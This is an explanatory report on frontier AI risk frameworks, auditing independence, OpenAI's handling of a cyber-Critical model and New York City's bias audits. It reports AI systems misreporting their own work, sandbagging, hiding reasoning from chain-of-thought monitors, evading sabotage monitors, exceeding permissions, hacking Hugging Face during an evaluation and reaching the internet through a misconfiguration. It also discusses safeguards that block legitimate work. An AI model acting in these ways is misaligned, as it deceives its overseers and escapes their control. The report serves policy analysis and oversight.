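# Evidence-based risk frameworks for frontier AI: capability testing, independent review and conflicts of interest

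## What an evidence-based risk framework requires

An evidence-based risk framework is a written policy that sets what a developer may do with an AI model based on tests of what the model can do and whether the measures meant to prevent harm work. These frameworks apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A typical framework lists the capabilities it treats as dangerous, explains how the developer will test for them, and attaches safeguards to each one. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

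METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a risk framework for frontier AI in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The companies wrote these policies themselves, and several have since rewritten them. Judging whether a framework constrains its company therefore requires examining the evidence behind each decision and who produced that evidence, as well as the text.

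### The chain of claims

Under a risk framework, the decision to release a model depends on a chain of claims. The first is about the harm, for example a mass-casualty biological attack by someone who could not have built the weapon alone. The second is about the capability that would make the attack possible, in this case the ability to guide a novice through the work as an expert adviser would. Evaluators then test whether the model has that ability and whether the safeguards keep malicious users from using it. Someone with the authority to do so then decides whether to release the model or hold it back.

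Any of these claims can be false while the rest are true. For example, if would-be attackers lack materials and laboratory skill more than they lack advice, a model could give excellent advice but add little to the risk.

Capability tests are also lopsided, because one clear success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure may only show that the testers gave up early. Evaluators therefore care a lot about elicitation, which means giving a model the prompting, tools, time and computing power to bring out its full ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper by more than forty researchers on how outsiders could check AI companies, adds that a model may deliberately underperform under test, which is known as sandbagging. It also notes that testers need a version of the model without its guardrails to learn the worst case, and for most frontier models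 only the developer can supply one.

Safeguards have to hold against people trying to break them, so they need more adversarial testing. Testers who count refusals of ordinary harmful requests learn little about whether the safeguards would stop an attacker who spends a week on the problem. They learn even less about one who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and runs them through several accounts, a method that academic researchers demonstrated before it appeared in real misuse.

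A developer can justify a release by showing either that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that the safeguards are sufficient even though the model has it. As models improve, developers will no longer be able to make the first argument. Yet Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found little outside work on whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat.

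Whatever the evidence shows, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. By default that is the company's management, which is also competing on capability, speed and market position. A developer can at least write out its full reasoning as an argument, with evidence for each step, so that critics can challenge specific claims. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power already use this format, called a safety case.

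### If-then commitments

Most frameworks turn this chain into a conditional promise. If a model has capability X, the developer will delay deployment or further development until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and has encouraged companies to adopt it, explained this general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

In his worked example, the developer first picks a tripwire, elsewhere called a capability threshold. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious novice interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

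The storage condition is needed because refusal training is easy to undo. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply with requests it used to refuse, so a safeguard that withstands every attack through the public product gives no protection once the weights are stolen. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, this means pausing development when warning signs suggest that the tripwire is near.

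The scheme is appealing because people can sign up to it without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive, and because it doesn't restrict models that fall short of the tripwire. But "substantial chance", "determined" and "reliably" each need a number or a test procedure to define them, and two honest evaluators could read the same results differently. Karnofsky accepts that whether any such commitment is wise depends on specifics like these, including which weapons count as catastrophic. OpenAI's framework, with its "High" and "Critical" levels, is a working version of the scheme. Regulators could also enforce if-then rules, but a company can rewrite its own voluntary commitments.

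### What an evaluation records and what a checklist records

Suppose two reviewers examine the same model, which may be close to the weapons tripwire. One of them uses a compliance checklist to confirm that the required documents and procedures exist. She finds a board-approved risk framework, a named official responsible for biological risk, a signed report that staff tested the model before release, and a procedure for handling incidents. She correctly ticks every box.

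Her colleague carries out a capability evaluation. He switches off the model's refusals, gives it search tools and several days, asks it for help with each stage of a harmless stand-in task, and has specialists grade the answers. He might record, to use invented numbers, that the model gave usable guidance on seven of the nine stages, and that with the refusals back on, a small team extracted the same guidance in an afternoon. His record is consistent with hers, but only his is evidence about whether the model has crossed the tripwire.

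A similar lesson comes from computer security, where clients hire penetration testers to attack their systems. Brundage and colleagues draw on this practice to argue that active attack is often a better test of security than a static checklist. The testers look for failures that nobody thought to write down, and they combine small weaknesses into large ones.

Capability evaluations also have blind spots. An evaluator may test the flagship product while a riskier internal version, with broader permissions, runs elsewhere in the company. Staff may change a filter or add a tool the week after the test. The public interface may be well defended while the servers that hold the weights are exposed. To find such problems, a reviewer needs to examine logs and decision records and interview staff. A checklist is inadequate if the reviewer only confirms that the documents exist.

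### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Lawmakers face a version of the same problem when they ask how much evidence a binding rule requires. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors argued that AI policy should follow scientific understanding, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to heavy measures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, reasoned similarly when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

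Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such a high bar can stop the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the product but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986, nine successful launches had helped lull engineers into a false sense of safety. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests also spent years calling for more research in bad faith, to delay regulation.

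Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and they concede that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, for instance by making them register models, report incidents or submit to an outside risk assessment. They argue that thin evidence is a reason to adopt process regulation, because it produces the missing information. They list fifteen such measures and compare seven jurisdictions against them as of February 2025. None of the seven fully required independent third-party risk assessment, though China, the European Union and South Korea had partial requirements.

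Most of the fifteen measures are duties to write things down. Casper and colleagues argue that these duties amount to more than a checklist because documents change behaviour when courts and the public can read them. Without a duty to document, companies have an incentive to leave dangers unrecorded, since lawyers commonly advise them not to put in writing anything about dangers that an opposing lawyer could find.

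The two camps are closer than they sound. By July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group were asking governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure of safety practices, and protect good-faith outside researchers from legal action. They also wanted evaluators and developers to state publicly whether the developer had paid for an evaluation and whether the evaluator was free to publish unfavorable results. The camps still disagree about how long to wait before restricting the models themselves.

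Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on disclosure and testing, since a demand for evidence is a poor reason to reject rules that would generate it. The tobacco comparison is weaker, because companies' past abuse of calls for evidence does not make every present call insincere. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating the other side as a single bloc. If-then rules offer some common ground, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree in advance on what a given test result would trigger. But these rules only work if someone runs the test and reports it honestly, and a developer may prefer not to know the result.

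### How a reviewer can be compromised

Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article asking for more evidence had company ties that it did not disclose. The five included a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. The group's 2025 article did list its authors' ties. These ties are conflicts of interest, meaning financial, employment, personal or access ties that give a reviewer a reason to favour one result. Readers cannot tell whether a conflict affected a finding, though a conflict does not make the finding false.

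Fees are the most familiar source of conflicts of interest. Enron and Wirecard are the standard warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. Other professions often consider a firm's independence at risk once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay below that threshold, because there are so few companies to audit. Economists have tested whether changing who pays pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, changes what they report.

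Equity is a particular problem in AI because many of the people who understand frontier models once built them and were paid partly in shares. If the company is still private, they may be unable to sell those shares at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

Loyalty to a former employer or hope of a future job can bias a reviewer. Joe Bak-Coleman's critical essay *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a revolving door between evaluators and industry. One of its examples is the head of an evaluation group who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), adds family ties to these conflicts of interest and gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who gets a job offer,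 at four times his salary, from the company he is evaluating.

A company's own safety staff face all three pressures. The company pays them, often partly in shares, and decides whether to promote them. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on these teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date.

Charitable funding removes the fee but can bring in the funder's interests. The Decoder reported that AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, has taken money from employees of leading AI companies and from the AI Underwriting Company. Two people from the AI Underwriting Company are co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the firm has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. An insurer has good reason to want accurate audits, so this tie is less worrying than a developer's fee would be, but the firm still has a stake in how much auditing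 takes place.

Dependence on future access is harder to remove, because it exists even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. An evaluator who wants to test the next model needs the developer's goodwill, and may soften a finding to keep it. The developer's power to choose its reviewer creates a similar problem, because the company can pass over people it expects to be difficult. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside groups would assess its internal models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the team and pick the staff they interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, a conflict of interest that the article discloses.

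### How much confidence an audit can give

Bommasani and Casper, who take opposite sides in the argument about evidence, both co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, although the paper notes that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim. The paper's main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit of an AI company.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
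|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system from outside, plus some internal information | Most of what the company states | Feasible now; early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, internal records, staff interviews | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
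| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade detection | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. The lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 largely means relying on direct evidence instead of the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to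 the cutting edge. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

The feasibility column calls for some caution because its dates for the upper levels assume investment that nobody had yet committed. The co-authors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of assessment and would be natural candidates to do more of it. The independence rules tighten as the levels rise. AAL-1 requires only that auditors make standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and limits how much an auditor can rely on any one client. AAL-3 is the first level that requires the audit to be funded by someone other than the company under audit.

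## From capability threshold to release decision: OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its own risk framework to GPT-6 Astra, a model that reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and released it in September with its strongest cyber functions restricted. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders took part in some of the testing, but OpenAI judged the results and made the decisions.

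OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks these capabilities because each could lead to what it calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document on its duties under Californian and European law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

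### The High and Critical levels

The framework sets two thresholds for each capability, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while one at Critical opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI defines the cybersecurity thresholds as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
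| What OpenAI fears | Many more attacks of the kinds that already happen | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example through military or industrial systems |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, add safeguards against misuse before outside release, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

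To assess a model's capability level, OpenAI first runs automated tests that approximate the dangerous ability. For each test, it sets in advance a score at which the model may have crossed a threshold. Reviewers who want more evidence can ask for a "deep dive", such as an assessment by human experts or an outside evaluator. Testers are supposed to use the model's most powerful settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The final determination is a judgement on all the evidence, so no score automatically places a model at High or Critical.

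OpenAI assesses the safeguards in a separate report. It can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A capable model might cause harm even without a malicious user, so OpenAI must also argue, for instance, that the model reliably follows instructions or that its overseers would stop it. Useful evidence includes how much effort expert attackers need to break the safeguards and how quickly staff fix newly discovered weaknesses.

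All of this has to show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard OpenAI did not quantify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online in April 2025, welcomed the new version's clearer structure but argued that the framework did not commit OpenAI to much, because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

In April 2025 OpenAI had also not worked out what Critical-standard safeguards would look like. It had no Critical models then and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

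### Who recommends and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation, so that, OpenAI says, the group cannot "filibuster".

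The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can review them and demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. The board can therefore stop a release, but the framework does not require the committee to approve releases beforehand.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. Outsiders depend much more on the company's choices. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for major releases but may redact or summarise them. It brings in outside evaluators when suitable ones are available and it decides that a release warrants deeper testing.

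### August: "cannot rule out" Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and later placed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at the same level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The tests had measured large advances in coding and hacking, though OpenAI published no scores at this stage. It judged the results strong enough to require extra precautions before testing was complete.

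That was a sensible way to handle inconclusive evidence, because staff would otherwise have kept training and using a possibly Critical model under ordinary controls while waiting for proof. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also had automated monitors read Astra's chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces as it works) whenever the model acted as an agent.

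The pause was partial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other jobs were still waiting. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

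The capability threshold was only part of the reason for the slowdown. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to that breach. Without the breach, the test results might have led to a smaller slowdown.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, but gave no total in money or lost time. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

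On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. Four days later it designated Astra as Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI should then halt further development unless it has already specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. By then it had described many specific controls, including isolation for untrusted code and a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a concern. But it had only promised to revise the framework, and its announcement of the designation still linked to the April 2025 version.

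Whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule therefore depends on whether controls described in blog posts count as a Critical standard. The controls are much more specific than the framework's entry for Critical models. But OpenAI did not say in those posts how well the controls as a whole had to perform before development could resume, which a standard would normally specify.

### September: Critical, and released

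OpenAI published more of its evidence on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that a model may have seen a test's material during training, so it built a newer version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. During this test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

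Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are direct evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. OpenAI still had to judge whether the results met the Critical definition, which refers to flaws of every severity in "many" critical systems. Its published examples cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, and it did not say how many systems would be enough. It said it based the designation on its investigation as a whole. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution, because a Critical model requires stronger safeguards. A Critical label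 also advertises how capable a model is, but OpenAI could have done that in a less burdensome way.

The company's judgement about safeguards is harder to trust, because an error here could let it release the model too early. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring to catch such requests, but it did not give a failure rate for the refusals, filters and monitoring combined. Since the framework sets no pass mark, an outsider cannot tell how close the whole system came to failing.

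OpenAI separately tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs that simulated the original evaluation, while Astra never tried. In another test, Astra never attempted to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused to approve its action.

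OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, also reports a simulation of over 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

The same document also reported that Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also evade OpenAI's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

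This weakens monitoring, which OpenAI had described as a backup in case alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended, failed. Astra seemed better behaved but could more easily hide bad behaviour. Its good alignment scores would be more reassuring if the monitors could reliably detect a model that was only pretending to behave. Transformer, a publication covering AI policy, quoted someone who works on monitoring at OpenAI and was very worried that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked. That worry doesn't prove Astra was doing so, but the person has relevant expertise.

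An outside review, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, ranked OpenAI's main safety claims by credibility. The claims that Astra had reached Critical and had become harder to monitor ranked highest. The second claim is easier to believe because OpenAI had little commercial reason to invent it. The reviewer doubted OpenAI's explanation that a new technique used in the model had little or nothing to do with the loss of monitorability.

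OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days. The company reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. The Next Web (2026) reported that the version for general use refuses to write even proof-of-concept attacks, and that business customers have to switch Astra on themselves. OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a less restricted version later.

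These limits make the model less useful as well as less dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards can mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI expected this and chose to launch with more restrictions than it eventually wanted.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

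OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but told the Wall Street Journal on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user, and at times tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

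Part of the difficulty was that the model had become better at finishing tasks, whereas earlier models sometimes stopped too soon. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported Jain's view that it is hard to train an agent to push through obstacles without exceeding its permissions. An agent is of little use if it stops whenever it is unsure, but it is dangerous if it treats every refusal as an obstacle.

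*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for each problem. Press accounts of the decision contained no scores. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quoted Jain's summary that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI judged that the measured decline was too large for release.

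OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its tendencies to deceive and to overstep permission, not because of a capability threshold. The Preparedness Framework deals with such tendencies mainly when OpenAI argues that its safeguards are adequate for a High or Critical model. It lists following instructions and not deceiving people as examples of what the company might try to show, but sets no pass mark for either. The decision looks cautious, but because the framework doesn't give the details of the standard OpenAI applied, outsiders cannot check whether the next model meets it.

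According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to find the cause of the problems, reward better behaviour in further training, and use the same underlying model as the base for later versions of GPT-6. Cancelling the launch delayed the company, but it kept most of its investment.

The cancellation also came during another pause. On 20 September, a model in training had used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report citing OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November. By then, OpenAI was using safety cases to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepted that this would slow its releases.

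### The developer as its own judge

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, chose the tests and judged the results, and it earns money from release. The Safety Advisory Group adds expertise, but its members owe their positions to the leaders they advise. In its posts of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not disclose what the group had recommended or whether the board's committee had reviewed the decisions, so readers of those posts cannot tell whether the internal checks changed anything.

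OpenAI can also revise its tests after a release. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card, which reports the model's safety tests, that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions. Tests need to improve, and publishing the change is better than hiding it. But a developer that controls both the tests and the pass mark could, by changing them, make a later model look safer without making it safer.

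The main evidence on the other side is that OpenAI made decisions that were to its own disadvantage. The August results were preliminary, and the word "many" in the Critical definition gave the company room to keep Astra at High, but it chose the stricter level, delayed training and paid for extra monitoring. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* pointed out that its rival Anthropic launched a new model the same day. A company that treated its framework only as publicity would probably have chosen an easier course.

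Still, the safer choice in these cases was often also in OpenAI's interest. After the Hugging Face breach, another incident could have brought lawsuits and regulation. Engadget reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. An agent that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back.

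The two interests conflicted most clearly over whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI decided they were, despite the weaker monitoring. It may well have been right, since it withheld the most dangerous functions from most users. But this decision also had the least precise standard, and it was where readers most needed an assessment from someone who did not profit from the release.

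### Anthropic's change on pausing

A promise to stop development is hardest to keep when competitors are close behind. METR listed conditional promises to halt development as a common element of company policies. Anthropic had made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy but dropped it in version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

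Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, dangerous models will arrive anyway, and the careful developer will have less influence over how the industry handles them. A pause by one company might then make the world no safer, or even less safe. The new policy instead relies heavily on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Critics saw the change as a retreat, and the publication Transformer headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses*. Companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when the new rule no longer requires Anthropic to stop. The company also has a stake in the definition of a "significant lead". Anthropic's argument is a good reason to seek a pause that binds every developer, but a weaker reason to trust each developer to decide when its own pause is worthwhile.

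OpenAI's framework also has a competitive exception, though a narrower one. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but not if the rival is merely close to releasing one. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI did not invoke this exception when it announced Astra's release.

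In 2026, OpenAI stopped important training while strong competitors were at work, which is some evidence that a company can pause alone. But one pause lasted two weeks and another 11 days. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, though it restarted the largest on 28 August, and it decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic's old promise had no time limit and could have required a much longer stop if adequate safeguards had been hard to build.

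## What document checks can show: New York City's bias audits and graded safety frameworks

Outsiders who cannot test a company's system can still check its paperwork, which costs little and needs no special access. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit, a set of prescribed calculations that show how different groups of applicants fare. These tools are much simpler than frontier models, but the law was the first of its kind in the world, and researchers and state auditors have since examined how it works in practice. Separately, researchers graded the written risk frameworks of twelve frontier AI developers.

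### What the bias audit calculates

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The auditor must at least test the tool for disparate impact, meaning whether it favours people of some sexes, races or ethnicities over others. An employer may use the tool only if an auditor has examined it within the past year, and must post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out the required calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

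The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

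American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. A ratio of 0.75 might prompt a closer look under federal discrimination law. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 complies by publishing it. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would not stop the employer from using that tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

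For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, so the published audit would show no difference. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

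The required calculation also leaves out age and disability, and does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The data behind the ratio

In *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities collected every bias audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They analysed 116 audits from 44 published reports and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most applicants.

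Suppose 20 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 30 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to about 0.63. If the tool selected all 20, women would do slightly better than men. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though they accept that this extreme case is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

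Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants, but may use test data when there are too few records. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which makes the calculation almost meaningless. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so in a large sample the result will look fair even if the real tool is biased.

Employers can also share one audit based on pooled records from several companies that use the same tool. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample. But employers use different cut-off scores, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit.

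### Who publishes and who checks

The law relies on publication, so for *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the documents as job seekers would. In late 2023 they spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, searching company websites and job-listing sites. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it tells us less about other kinds of work.

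The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and two companies with the same software can reach different answers. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, judged that the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

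Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, while a published low ratio could help someone win much more than that in a discrimination case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Yet *Null Compliance* counted only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in published audits (its summary figure of 96% above 0.8 implies a few more).

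The interviews are weaker evidence than the count, but selective publication would explain both. Some unfavourable results still became public. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their larger sample. This is compatible with the earlier count, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

The rule is meant to keep auditors independent. They cannot work for the employer or vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. But the employer still hires the auditor. A member of the public warned that auditors are also businesses and may favour large clients, in a comment that DCWP posted on its web page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

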